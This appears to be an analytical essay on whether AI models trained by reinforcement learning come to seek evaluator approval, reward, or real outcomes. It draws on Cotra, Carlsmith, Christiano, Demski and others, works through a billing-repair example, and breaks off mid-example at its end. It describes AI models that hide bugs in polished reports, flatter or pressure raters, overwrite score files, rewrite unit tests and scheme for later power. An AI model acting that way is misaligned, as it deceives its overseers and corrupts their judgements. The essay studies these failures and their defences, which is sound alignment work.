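# Evaluator approval as an AI model's goal: between reward and real outcomes

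## Where an evaluator's approval sits between outcomes and reward

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by letting it act, having an evaluator score the result, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. AI companies use it to turn language models into assistants and software agents. The evaluator may be a person who rates answers, a second model that predicts such ratings, or a program that checks whether code runs. Training may give the model a goal, in the sense that its choices steer towards the same result across many situations. That result could be the evaluator's approval, which lies between two other possible goals: the real effects of the model's work and the number that the training algorithm uses. Models with any of these three goals can look the same as long as good work, approval and a high number occur together.

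Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* describes how a neural network is trained. The network is a large web of connections, and its weights are the strengths of those connections. Developers give the network an example of the task and score its attempt numerically. An algorithm called stochastic gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised the score. After millions or billions of repetitions, the network scores well on tasks like those it has practised. Developers can observe what it does but usually know little about how it does it. Cotra compares the process to hiring staff, who may do the same job well because they believe in the company, enjoy the work or want money.

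### From an action to a weight update

Several events separate what a model does from the change in its weights:

action → outcome → what the evaluator observes → judgement → recorded reward → weight update

The outcome is what the model's action causes in the world, whether or not anyone observes it. The evaluator sees some of the outcome, often through a report that the model itself wrote, and forms a judgement. Approval is a favourable judgement. Software then records a number to represent the judgement, and the training algorithm uses this recorded reward to update the model's weights. Any of these steps can go wrong. For example, the evaluator may see too little of the outcome or misread what it sees, and the recorded number may differ from the one the evaluator meant to give.

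A model can raise its reward at many points along the chain from outcomes to reward. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra (2022) lists ways a powerful model working in the wider world could do this. It could deliver good outcomes such as profits or discoveries, arrange events or change records so that outcomes seem good, threaten people until they reward it more highly, or edit the reward directly and stop anyone from changing it back. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* separates two of the cases that people group together as "wireheading", the usual word for an agent short-circuiting its own reward. In specification gaming, the agent arranges the world so that the reward function gives a high value in a way its creators did not intend. In input tampering, the agent feeds the function the inputs that a desirable world would have produced.

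Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, divides the chain at the point where observation starts. The "reward process" is everything from that point to the weight update. The "specified goal" is what this process rewards across a wide range of situations in which nobody tampers with it. He concedes that the line blurs quickly, since some training set-ups have no obvious sensor at which observation begins. Under this division, an evaluator's approval is part of the reward process, one step before the numerical reward.

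Carlsmith defines an episode as the span of time over which training gradients actively push a model to optimise. He warns against assuming that an episode matches a convenient unit such as one conversation, because training may reward consequences beyond it. As evidence, he cites a 2020 experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which a seemingly short-sighted learning rule produced simple agents that optimised across episodes.

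Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* has a definition that is easier to apply: an episode is the set of actions that share reward with the current action. If a model does a piece of work and then earns a separate score for confessing its shortcuts, the work and the confession are two episodes. If several transcripts feed into one score, they form a single episode. In basic policy-gradient training, which adjusts behaviour directly, the quantity that reinforces an action at step t is its return,

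G_t = r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ discounts later rewards. Language models commonly get one reward at the end. With no discount (γ = 1), every action in the episode then has the same return, and all of them pull towards the same final score.

### Four ways to repair a billing program

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to repair a billing program that has been charging some customers the wrong amount. The agent works on the code and sends a report to a human rater, who scores it from 0 to 10. A file stores the score, the training algorithm reads the file, and the episode ends. The agent has four options, with illustrative figures for each. "True value" measures, on the same scale, how good the result is for the company and its customers.

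| Option | True value | Rater's judgement at the end of the episode | Recorded reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A. Make an honest partial fix and report what remains broken | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B. Send a polished report that hides a bug | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| C. Send a message that flatters and pressures the rater | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| D. Overwrite the score file | 0 | 1 | 10 |

A model whose goal is a good outcome compares 6, 2, 2 and 0 and chooses the honest partial fix. A model whose goal is the rater's approval at the end of the episode compares 6, 8, 9 and 1 and sends the flattering message. A model whose goal is recorded reward overwrites the file, because that gives it 10 instead of 9. The approval-seeking model has no reason to overwrite the file, because changing the recorded reward doesn't improve the rater's low opinion of a program that nobody has repaired.

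These choices depend on whether the agent can overwrite its score and how well the rater judges its work. If an engineer locks the score file, the model that wants recorded reward sends the flattering message too. Overwriting is also less attractive than the table suggests if it may fail. Let p be the chance that it works, and suppose that after a failure the rater's own score of 1 stands. The expected reward is then 10p + (1 − p), or 1 + 9p, which exceeds the 9 for flattery only when p is above 8/9, or about 89 per cent. Below that level of confidence, the model that wants recorded reward makes the same choice as the one that wants the rater's approval. If a better rater saw through both the polished report and the flattery and gave each a 2, the approval-seeking model would choose the honest fix, and only the model that wants recorded reward would choose differently.

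Good behaviour in training is therefore weak evidence about the goal behind it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) makes the same point about evaluators, which it calls graders: wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that pursues the grader's judgement behaves identically to one that pursues the intended objective.

This difference affects how models behave when circumstances change. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives the example of models that cheat on their training tasks. If they cheat because of a coherent desire for reward, a more capable model with the same desire has reason to seek reward in new ways, which might include manipulating people or taking control from them. If they cheat because of a collection of narrow habits tuned to the training tasks, they are unlikely to pursue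 unprecedented strategies competently.

### Why a model trained on reward need not want it

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training a model on reward does not imply that it will want reward, and that in general it won't. On this account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever an agent puts rubbish in a bin. The network is probably processing rubbish and bins at the time, so the button press reinforces that processing. The agent may later work out that the button drives its training, but it still has no motive to seize the button for reward, because its training has never reinforced a concern with button presses. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably chooses reward over the finished task when it can have only one. In the billing case, such an agent overwrites the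 file.

Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't show it will produce a model that aims at reward, because training selects just as much for whatever goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally hard for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected animals for genetic fitness without producing animals that try to maximise it.

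Evaluator approval goes along with reward, and a working billing program often does too. Selection for reward therefore doesn't show which one a model has as its goal. Approval remains a possible goal, but selection gives no reason to favor it over the others.

The essay has limits that matter for present systems. It addresses policy-gradient methods, and Turner had not yet analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model, one that has already learned to predict vast amounts of text. Such a model has learned about reward, raters and reinforcement learning before its first episode. It can therefore start with computations about the evaluator that reward could strengthen, whereas the agent with the bin had none. Turner also accepted that intelligent agents would probably care about reward as a secondary matter, and denied only that it would be their main motive.

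Carlsmith agrees that reward-seeking is a substantive hypothesis and that the structure of training does not settle whether it is true. But he takes goals close to reward especially seriously because they lead to highly rewarded behaviour, above all in a model with situational awareness, which understands that it is in training and what the training rewards. Another reason is that developers can detect and penalise goals that easily diverge from reward. If a model values curiosity, for example, they can put it in a setting where curiosity is not rewarded and penalise it for exploring anyway.

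### Saints, sycophants and schemers

Carlsmith sorts the goal-directed models that training might produce into four classes. He illustrates the first two with an AI that earns reward for collecting gold coins. A training saint wants the coins, which are the specified goal. A misgeneralised model wants something close to them, such as gold objects in general, because coins were the only gold in its training environment. If gold cupcakes are easier to find than coins, the saint still collects coins, while the misgeneralised model collects cupcakes and loses reward. A reward-on-the-episode seeker understands the training process and values doing well by some part of it for its own sake. A schemer also seeks reward on the episode, but as a means of gaining power later for itself or other AIs. Carlsmith expects that real models may mix these motives and treats the pure types as a simplification.

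Carlsmith's class of reward-on-the-episode seekers excludes a model that wants as much reward as possible over all time. If that wish led the model to perform well now in order to gain power later, Carlsmith would count it as a schemer. The same test applies to approval. A model is a reward-on-the-episode seeker if it wants the rater's good opinion until the score goes in, and nothing afterwards. If it wants to be well thought of next year, it has a stake in what happens after the episode, which could give it a schemer's reasons for behaving well in training.

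Cotra offers a simpler division centred on approval. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials that the child designs. Some applicants are Saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Others are Sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. Schemers want the company's wealth and power for their own purposes. All three types can pass an eight-year-old's tests, much as very capable models might pass any test that people devise.

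Cotra writes that a Sycophant model will "very literally and single-mindedly pursue human approval". People sometimes approve of the wrong thing. A model that gives financial advice, and wins approval when customers seem to make money, may steer them into Ponzi schemes with very high paper returns. A model that wins approval for developing vaccines quickly may secretly release pathogens it already understands. Cotra adds that Sycophants may learn to tamper with the cameras and sensors people rely on, so that the news always looks good. This wins approval by changing what the evaluator observes, without altering the recorded score.

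Redwood Research pairs Cotra's sycophant and schemer with Carlsmith's distinction between models that seek reward as an end and models that seek it as a means. The match is close, but Carlsmith's category of reward-on-the-episode seekers is wider than Cotra's category of sycophants. A sycophant sends the billing rater a flattering message, while a reward-on-the-episode seeker might do that or might overwrite the score file, depending on which part of the reward process it values.

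Carlsmith himself writes that reward-on-the-episode seekers might generalise in very different ways. One might try to manipulate sensor readings, another the evaluations made by people or reward models, and another the numbers in a database. He considers the whole matter messy and calls for experiments. Even the final reward can mean either the number the training algorithm uses or the number in the log. Redwood Research considers a model that values the former and finds a bug that lets it overwrite that number. The model exploits the bug even if the software's tests fail and the logged reward stays low. Carlsmith also distinguishes a model that cares about the reward it will actually receive from one that cares about the reward it would receive if developers picked the episode for evaluation. Only the first has a reason to get its episode picked.

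Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, an automated check in testing or a monitor that watches the model after release. A reward-seeker may value reward, grader approval or the approval of whoever oversees it, either as an end or as a means to something else. This definition suits their aim of measuring whether behaviour follows beliefs about the grader, but it doesn't distinguish the model that flatters the rater from the model that overwrites the file.

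They do exclude models that merely score well. In an experiment that OpenAI described in 2016, a boat-racing agent learned to circle and crash into targets for points, but it had no notion of a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the same team's shorter account, gives the present-day example of a coding model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. It may do so from a narrow habit, without reasoning about reward.

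### Whether approval is itself the specified goal

When the reward comes from people's ratings, it is not obvious whether training specifies good work or the approval of good work. Carlsmith disagreed about this with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Hubinger distinguishes models that value the training objective through a direct representation of it, models that value it through a pointer to something in their picture of the world, and deceptive models. Carlsmith objected that, for an AI rewarded for gold coins, this list omits a model that simply wants reward on the episode.

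Hubinger replied that the objection weakens if one replaces "gold coins" with "human approval", the case that concerned him most. A model whose goal points at its concept of human approval is then the most plausible sycophant or reward-maximiser that training might produce, and the contrast with the deceptive model becomes one between sycophant and schemer. Carlsmith was wary of treating approval as the specified goal. He thought the more natural candidate was what the humans approve of, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, just as coins are the specified goal when the process rewards collecting coins.

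Whether an approval-seeking model counts as a success or a failure of training depends on the specified goal. If that goal is approval, the model is a training saint. If the goal is honest and helpful work, the model is pursuing the reward process instead of the work that process rewards.

Carlsmith's view is most convincing for his own example, a nearly perfect process that rewards a model for how helpful, harmless and honest it really is. The billing rater is less reliable. Without any tampering, it gives the polished report an 8 and the honest fix a 6. Carlsmith's own test is what an untampered process rewards across many situations. By that test, this rater rewards reports that look good, and Hubinger's description fits at least as well. Carlsmith himself doubts that the idea of a single privileged specified goal would hold up under much scrutiny, because the answer changes with how much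 of the reward process one holds fixed. Calling approval the specified goal would not make the approval-seeking model any safer, because the model would still send the flattering message.

### When the evaluator is a set of tests

The billing rater is a person whose opinion can differ from the number in the file. Many software agents train against unit tests instead, which are short programs that check whether code gives the right output for given inputs. The only approval there is a pass or a fail, which a script converts into a number, so approval and score are nearly the same. They can differ only if something alters the stored number after the tests have run, as with the bug in Redwood Research's example.

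Changing the tests differs from changing the reward directly, because it alters the evaluator, which then produces the reward as usual. Højmark and colleagues studied two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks graded only by unit tests, and both had learned to rewrite the test files. A model would have reason to do this whether its goal was to pass the tests or to get the reward.

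A reward model is an intermediate case between the tests and the human rater. It is a network that outputs a score, so its verdict is almost the same thing as that score. But developers train it to predict what people would think, so a model that learns to score well might be aiming at the score or at the human opinion that the score is meant to predict. These aims differ wherever the reward model predicts that opinion badly.

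## Whether a model seeking approval would manipulate its evaluator

An approval-seeking model has a motive to manipulate its evaluator if its goal is to get approval after it acts. It has no such motive if its goal is to do what the evaluator would approve of before being influenced by the action. Models with these two goals behave alike in ordinary work, but differ when an action can change the evaluator.

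Let A_later be the verdict that the evaluator gives after the action, and let A_now(a) be the verdict that the same evaluator, still unchanged, would give on action a. The model can't be certain of either, so it works with expected values, written E. The two rules are:

- choose argmax over a of E[A_later | a]
- choose argmax over a of E[A_now(a)]

"Argmax over a" means the action that makes the quantity largest. Under the later-verdict rule, the action helps cause the verdict, so any effect that improves the verdict counts in the action's favour, including a change in the evaluator. Under the present-verdict rule, the action is only what the evaluator judges.

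In the billing example, suppose someone had described each plan in full to the rater beforehand, including the hidden bug and the purpose of the flattery.

| Option | Verdict after the action | Verdict of the present rater, who knows the whole plan |
|---|---:|---:|
| A. Honest partial fix | 6 | 6 |
| B. Polished report that hides a bug | 8 | 1 |
| C. Message that flatters and pressures the rater | 9 | 0 |
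| D. Overwriting the score file | 1 | 0 |

The later-verdict agent sends the flattering message and the present-verdict agent makes the honest fix. Making flattery less reliable would also restrain the later-verdict agent. If flattery works with probability q, and a rater who notices it gives 0, the message's expected rating is 9q, which beats the polished report only when q is above 8/9. A more persuasive model has a higher q, so this protection weakens as models improve. The value of q makes no difference to the present-verdict agent, because the rater objects to the plan to flatter even if it is sure to succeed.

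The polished report gets a 1 only if the rater knows about the bug. A rater with the same standards who saw only the report would give it an 8, and the present-verdict agent would then send it. Judging by the present evaluator removes the agent's motive to change that evaluator, but not its motive to exploit the evaluator's mistakes.

It also allows some influence. If the rater has misunderstood how the company's discounts work, the agent can send the pricing rules, which will change later verdicts, because a rater who wants to know the rules approves of this. But the agent will also flatter a rater who enjoys flattery and would happily agree to receive more of it.

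### Demski's easy and hard problems

Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment theory, reached a similar distinction in two steps in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). He starts with a standard reinforcement learning agent, which predicts the reward it will get and acts to maximise it. Such an agent has an incentive to hack whatever supplies the reward, which Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading.

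Punishing attempts at tampering is a poor solution, because designers would have to think of every attempt in advance. Demski describes a system that learns from examples to recognise bridge-building and then acts to make its recogniser respond. It could play a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. Designers can add training examples of a television in front of the camera, labelled as failures, but the system may keep learning new tricks while the recogniser stays fixed.

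An observation-utility agent avoids the easy problem by assessing future plans with its current utility function, the part of the agent that rates how good a result is, rather than by predicting what that function will output later. A plan to rewrite the function so that it outputs larger numbers usually scores badly, because the current function assigns no value to the result.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this design under the name current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. Let S_t be the state of the world at time t and Θ_t the settings of the reward function at that time. An agent planning at time k normally maximises

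Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), summed over the future steps t = k+1, …, m

whereas a current-RF agent maximises

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k), summed over the same steps.

The only change is that Θ_k replaces Θ_t. The agent still uses the reward function to value future states, but with its current settings, so raising the future settings adds nothing directly to the total.

A current-RF agent can still have a reason to influence its future settings, as Everitt and colleagues show with a small grid world. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Walking past a user corrects the settings, and standing on certain tiles switches them between +1 and −1. A standard agent switches both settings to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. One version of the current-RF agent accounts for how new settings would change its later behaviour,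 so it avoids both the user and the switches and keeps collecting rocks. Another version plans as if its present reward function will govern all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds.

The risk shown by the rock-collecting agent also applies to an agent that seeks approval. Suppose the billing rater is about to take a course that will make them stricter about undisclosed bugs. An agent that plans many steps ahead by the rater's present standards may expect its later self to follow the stricter standards. That would be a loss by the present standards, so the agent has a reason to manipulate the rater into missing the course, to keep their standards from changing. The present-verdict rule prevents this only if the rater gets to judge the interference itself and objects to it.

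Everitt and colleagues' results also depend on assumptions that suit software better than a person. One is that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's choices. If others can see it, the agent may want to change it, for instance to convince them that it will cooperate. A rater's opinions are never private in this sense, because they affect whether the rater renews a contract or recommends a product. An agent that values those outcomes could have a reason to change the rater's mind even if it doesn't value a higher score.

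Demski's hard problem appears when the utility function has to refer to a human. The designers must define how much the human likes a plan, and the agent can usually manipulate that liking. An observation-utility agent whose utility function gives high value to a high verdict from the rater solves the easy problem, because it does not tamper with that function. It still manipulates the rater by sending the flattering message, because its current function assigns the result a 9.

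The observation-utility design moves the reward function inside the agent's decision process, so that the agent uses it to judge plans instead of trying to obtain outputs from it. Approval-directed agents, the second step, are an attempt to do the same with the human. Demski describes these agents as maximising human approval of individual actions, without planning to maximise overall approval. Demski lists two difficulties: whether anyone can trust the agent's learned model of human evaluation, and whether such agents can compete with systems that plan ahead.

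### Christiano's proposal

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the design in 2014 in *Approval directed agents*. He imagines a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't normally rate anything. In the simplest version, Arthur has a system that can assign a probability to any English sentence. Arthur uses it to predict the rating Hugh would give, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide how good the action was.

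Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the quality of its decisions is limited by whichever of them is less able. In chess it plays moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best moves. Christiano proposes raising this limit by equipping Hugh better. In exchange for the limit, Christiano expects mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh were apathetic and judged actions superficially, Arthur would work half-heartedly, and people would soon notice unless Hugh had approved of hiding the problem. An agent with a badly specified goal, by contrast, would have a motive to hide the problem.

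Christiano also considers a harder case, in which Arthur must learn what Hugh approves of from examples alone. At each step T, Arthur takes the action with the highest expected value of approval_T(a) and records what it observes. Hugh can enter a rating for any action at any time, including actions Arthur did not take. Christiano compares Arthur with AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that maximises the total reward it expects. A clever enough Arthur would work out that "approval" refers to whatever Hugh later enters, but Christiano writes that "Arthur will make no effort to manipulate these judgments."

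A reader challenged that sentence in the comments, arguing that Arthur looks much like an AIXI that maximises only its next reward. Arthur could learn that seizing the input terminal and entering the maximum rating would earn that action the maximum rating. Christiano answered that a short-sighted AIXI is far less dangerous than the ordinary kind, since it tries to take over only if it can succeed in a single step. He agreed that it still has some undesired behaviours, which the version of Arthur that learns from examples shares. The reader replied that the single-step condition may not limit it much, because one action could cut the terminal's connection and start a takeover that runs for as long as it needs to, ending with a maximum rating for that first action. Arthur might also find a flaw in human psychology and use it on whoever enters the next rating.

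Christiano defended the original claim by separating two effects of an action. An action determines which of Hugh's ratings applies to Arthur, and it may also change those ratings by changing Hugh. He said the short-sighted AIXI cares about both effects, while Arthur cares only about which action gets the higher rating. Suppose action X makes Hugh add 0.2 to every rating he gives, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. Arthur does Y because Y gets the higher rating whatever state Arthur expects Hugh to be in. Hugh can express this preference because he also rates actions that Arthur didn't take.

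This answers the objection when manipulation raises every rating equally. The reader then described an argument that would convert Hugh to an alien system of values and make him rate Arthur highly. That would change the order of Hugh's ratings as well as their level. Christiano replied by comparing the ratings that Hugh and a converted Hugh would each give to doing nothing and to presenting the argument.

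The billing figures show how this works. Before any flattery the rater gives the honest fix 6 and the flattering message 0. Suppose that a rater who has read the message would give the honest fix 2 and the message 9. AIXI compares 6, the result of being honest, with 9, the result of flattering, and sends the message. Arthur instead uses one estimate of the rater's state for both options. Let h be the probability, in Arthur's own estimate, that it will send the message. Then:

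- honest fix: 6(1 − h) + 2h = 6 − 4h
- flattering message: 0(1 − h) + 9h = 9h

Arthur sends the message if 9h is greater than 6 − 4h, which happens when h is above 6/13, or about 46 per cent. (Christiano's comment attaches the two probabilities the other way round, but his conclusion, that Arthur manipulates Hugh if it thinks this likely enough, requires the order used here.)

So Arthur's choice depends on what it expects itself to do, and either expectation is self-fulfilling. If Arthur is sure it will be honest, it compares 6 with 0 and is honest. If it is sure it will flatter the rater, it compares 2 with 9 and flatters. Christiano acknowledged that it was hard to know which would happen and said lower-level parts of the agent would have to settle it. He saw this as a real difference from AIXI, which manipulates Hugh whenever it can't get the maximum reward some other way. But it is a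 much weaker assurance than the sentence the reader had challenged.

Christiano's case does not depend on this calculation, because he named two larger protections. Designers can make each action too small to contain a whole plan for taking control, and they can define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action did not happen. This definition is the present-verdict rule, which fixes the ratings at 6 and 0 whatever Arthur expects itself to do, so the honest fix gets the higher rating. The reader's objection is therefore correct if Arthur predicts the rating Hugh will enter, but Christiano's claim holds if Arthur uses the rating Hugh would give unaffected by the action.

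Even a hypothetical Hugh has to learn what the action is, which creates another opportunity for manipulation. Another reader asked whether the agent would look for whatever stimulus made the imagined Hugh approve most, even if it amounted to hypnosis. Someone in the thread replied that this happens only if some part of the agent below the lowest approval-directed level is pursuing a goal of its own. *Approval directed agents* explains that Arthur's internal decisions can also follow Hugh's approval, so that Arthur performs a calculation because Hugh would approve of performing it. Hugh would not approve of a search for hypnotic sentences, so Arthur never starts one. The difficulty is building an agent that works this way throughout. Christiano thought the most important open question was probably whether an intelligent approval-directed agent could work without internal goal-directed behaviour.

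### Approval if someone rates the episode

Developers rate only some of what a model does, so Carlsmith's distinction between actual reward and reward conditional on evaluation also applies to approval. The distinction concerns a different kind of manipulation, in which the model influences whether anyone judges its work.

Suppose developers rate one billing episode in ten, and an unrated episode earns no approval. The agent can add an alarming note to its flattering message. The note raises the chance of a rating to one in two, but it irritates the rater and lowers the rating from 9 to 7. An agent that wants actual approval adds the note, because this raises its expected approval from 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 to 0.5 × 7 = 3.5. An agent that wants the approval it would get if rated leaves the note out, because 9 is higher than 7. If both agents learn that nobody will rate the episode, the first has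 nothing to gain from any option. The second still leaves the note out, because its choice doesn't depend on whether the episode is rated.

A model that seeks conditional approval, meaning the verdict its rater would give if asked, has no motive to attract or avoid a rating. But if that verdict is the one the rater would give after reading the model's message, the model still has a motive to flatter. To lose both motives, it would have to care about the verdict the rater would give if asked now, before the message has influenced them.

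Carlsmith distinguishes models that aim to satisfy a fixed reward process from models that aim for high reward from whatever process will evaluate them. A model of the first kind, trained in 2023, might still aim in 2024 to behave in ways the 2023 process would score highly, even though nobody runs that process any more. Changing the 2024 raters would not help it achieve that aim. A model of the second kind has an incentive to predict how the process will change, and perhaps to manipulate it.

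However, a model whose evaluator is permanently fixed can't follow later corrections to the evaluator's standards. If the 2023 raters had a blind spot and the developers correct it in 2024, the model keeps serving the old standards. The present-verdict rule uses the evaluator's current standards at each decision, so the model can follow a correction once the evaluator has accepted it. The rule prevents manipulation only while the evaluator at each step would reject the next attempt to change its standards. A series of small changes, each acceptable to the evaluator at the time, could still produce standards that the original evaluator would have rejected.

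### Pride and the imagined role model

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like a human brain, argued in March 2026 that people already use something like the present-verdict rule. In his example, Alex is proud of being honest and greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. He may even be confident that the trick would work. But when he considers it, he imagines Hugh being appalled, so the plan immediately feels bad and he drops it.

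Although the real Hugh would be impressed once the trick had succeeded, Alex acts on how an imagined Hugh judges the plan while Alex is still forming it. Byrnes attributes this to what he calls Approval Reward, a hypothesised part of the brain's innate reward system that gives people a small burst of pleasure when they see themselves as the kind of person someone they admire would like them to be. In the discussion that followed, he distinguished this from planning to gain approval or status. He said some people act on their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or that the people they care about most will despise them for it.

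The analogy gives some reason to think that a capable mind can want approval and still refuse to cheat for it, but it is limited evidence about AI systems. The brain mechanism is a hypothesis, and Byrnes concedes that Alex might play the trick anyway. People who want to be admired also deceive their admirers fairly often. The imagined Hugh protects the real one only if Alex believes that Hugh cares about honesty and if that belief affects Alex's choice.

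Byrnes says he doesn't yet know how to solve either of Demski's two difficulties. The first is that the evaluator inside the agent has to be a learned predictor of the human's judgements. A person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and a useful AI system might need billions or trillions of such judgements. No human could supply that many, and the plans would be in terms of the AI's own picture of the world, which people may be unable to read. The predictions will sometimes be wrong, and one commenter pointed out that if imagined approval drifts away from what is actually good, nothing corrects it.

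Demski's bridge example suggests one way the stand-in could go wrong from the start. If people label the training examples, the hypothesis that "building a bridge" means "whatever the people labelled as building a bridge" fits those examples at least as well as the intended meaning. More examples can't rule it out, since people label those too. Records of approval have the same weakness. Reading approval as "whatever the rater ends up entering" fits them at least as well as reading it as the rater's honest judgement of the action. A stand-in that learned the first reading would bring back the later verdict and the motive to manipulate it.

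The second difficulty is the loss of capability. Demski's concern was that approval of single actions seems to give up planning ahead. Byrnes's concern is the limits of the supervisor's knowledge. An AI system working on futuristic nanotechnology may consider an idea that its supervisor has never heard of, and a faithful imitation of that supervisor has no opinion on whether the idea is any good. The supervisor could wait and judge the finished device, but then the agent would again be working for a later verdict.

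## Fooling an evaluator without changing it

The present-verdict rule still lets an agent benefit from what its evaluator doesn't know. In the billing example, a rater who sees only the report prefers the polished report that hides a bug over the honest partial fix, by 8 to 6, even though the rater's standards haven't changed.

Giving raters the facts shows whether they were fooled or manipulated. A rater fooled by a polished report cuts its score from 8 to 1 after finding the bug. A rater won over by flattery may keep the score high even after hearing about the bug, because the flattery changed how they judge the work. The two problems also need different remedies, and hidden bugs call for an evaluator who sees more or reasons better.

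Imperfect checks can deter a particular trick. Suppose the rater tests the program and finds the bug with probability d. If the polished report gets 8 when the bug is missed and 1 when it is found, its expected rating is 8 − 7d, which is below the honest fix's rating of 6 when d is above 2/7, about 29 per cent. But the agent could write many reports and hide many kinds of bug, and it needs only one combination that the rater's tests usually miss. The error in its choice therefore depends partly on how many options it compares.

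### Why the best-rated option is usually overrated

An agent that chooses the highest-rated option picks up some rating errors, even if it never looks for them. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse. Suppose each option's rating U is its true value V plus an error X, where V and X are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Variances of independent quantities add, so U has variance 2 and standard deviation √2, about 1.41.

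The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. Ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the best rating among 100 options averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of ratings, so E[V | U] = U/2, and on average half of the winning rating is error. The winner's true value averages 1.77, whereas an agent that could see true values would average 2.51.

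| Options compared | Winner's expected rating | Expected true value | Expected error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

Under these assumptions, searching more options still helps, because the true value of the top-rated option rises along with the error in its rating. It helps less when the evaluator is less accurate. If errors have three times the standard deviation of values, they make up 90 per cent of the top rating, and the best-rated of 100 options has a true value of only about 0.79.

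### When a few errors are very large

Huge errors are extremely rare when errors are normally distributed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that size grows, so an extreme total usually comes from one extreme component. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied an agent that picks at random among all options rated above some threshold. They proved that if errors are heavy-tailed and values have sufficiently lighter tails, then as the threshold rises, the expected value of the choice falls back to that of an option picked without looking at the ratings. If errors have very light tails and values have no upper limit, the expected value keeps rising.

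A wider search can do harm if the example changes slightly. Suppose one option in a thousand also has a flaw that makes the evaluator overrate it by 20 points. An agent that compares 100 options finds a flawed one about one time in ten, and the true value of its choice averages about 1.6. An agent that compares 10,000 usually finds about ten flawed options and chooses among them, so the true value of its choice averages about 1.1. If every large flaw added the same 20 points, a still wider search would eventually help again, because the agent could pick the best of many equally overrated options. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a wider search keeps finding larger ones.

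Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored random strings and text from a chat model, and searched for inputs with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one set of random strings gave an ambiguous result. This is mildly reassuring because light-tailed scores are evidence, though not proof, of light-tailed errors.

The results on thresholds also assume that error is independent of value, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. It is false in the billing example, where hiding the bug leaves the program worse and the rating too high, and polishing the report takes time away from working on the code.

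### What a partly sighted evaluator rewards

The billing rater makes the error because they read the report and never see the code. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when human evaluators see only part of what an AI system does. The human in their model has fixed preferences and no changing state of mind, so the agent cannot manipulate the human and can gain unearned approval only by fooling them.

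Let s be the full sequence of events, G(s) its true worth and O(s) the part the human sees. The human forms a belief B about which events could lie behind the observation, and rates it by their average worth:

G_obs(s) = E[G(s′)], where s′ is drawn from B(s′ | O(s))

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its true score J is the average of G(s) over the events it produces, and its apparent score J_obs is the average of G_obs(s). Lang and colleagues analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's comparisons of its behaviour. They show that if the algorithm wrongly assumes the human sees everything, it favours the policy with the highest J_obs, given unlimited data and observations that follow predictably from events. An agent whose goal is the approval of an evaluator who sees only part of what happens has reason to choose the same policy.

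Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the human overestimates the policy's results and E⁻ the average amount by which the human underestimates them. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose one policy has the highest apparent score but not the highest true score, and a second has the highest true score but not the highest apparent score. The human must then overestimate the first policy more than the second (a higher E⁺) or underestimate it less (a lower E⁻). Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy raises its apparent score and the human overestimates it more. They call it overjustification when a policy gives up real value while making the human underestimate it less. The first policy must do at least one of these relative to the second.

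In one of their examples, an agent has installed graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and may go on to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and a failed attempt costs 5. A failure whose error message the agent has suppressed costs 6, because the human dislikes concealment. The human reads only a log. If it contains no message about CUDA, the agent may have skipped the installation or hidden a failure, and "suspicion" is the probability the human gives to a hidden failure. The formulas of Lang and colleagues give these scores:

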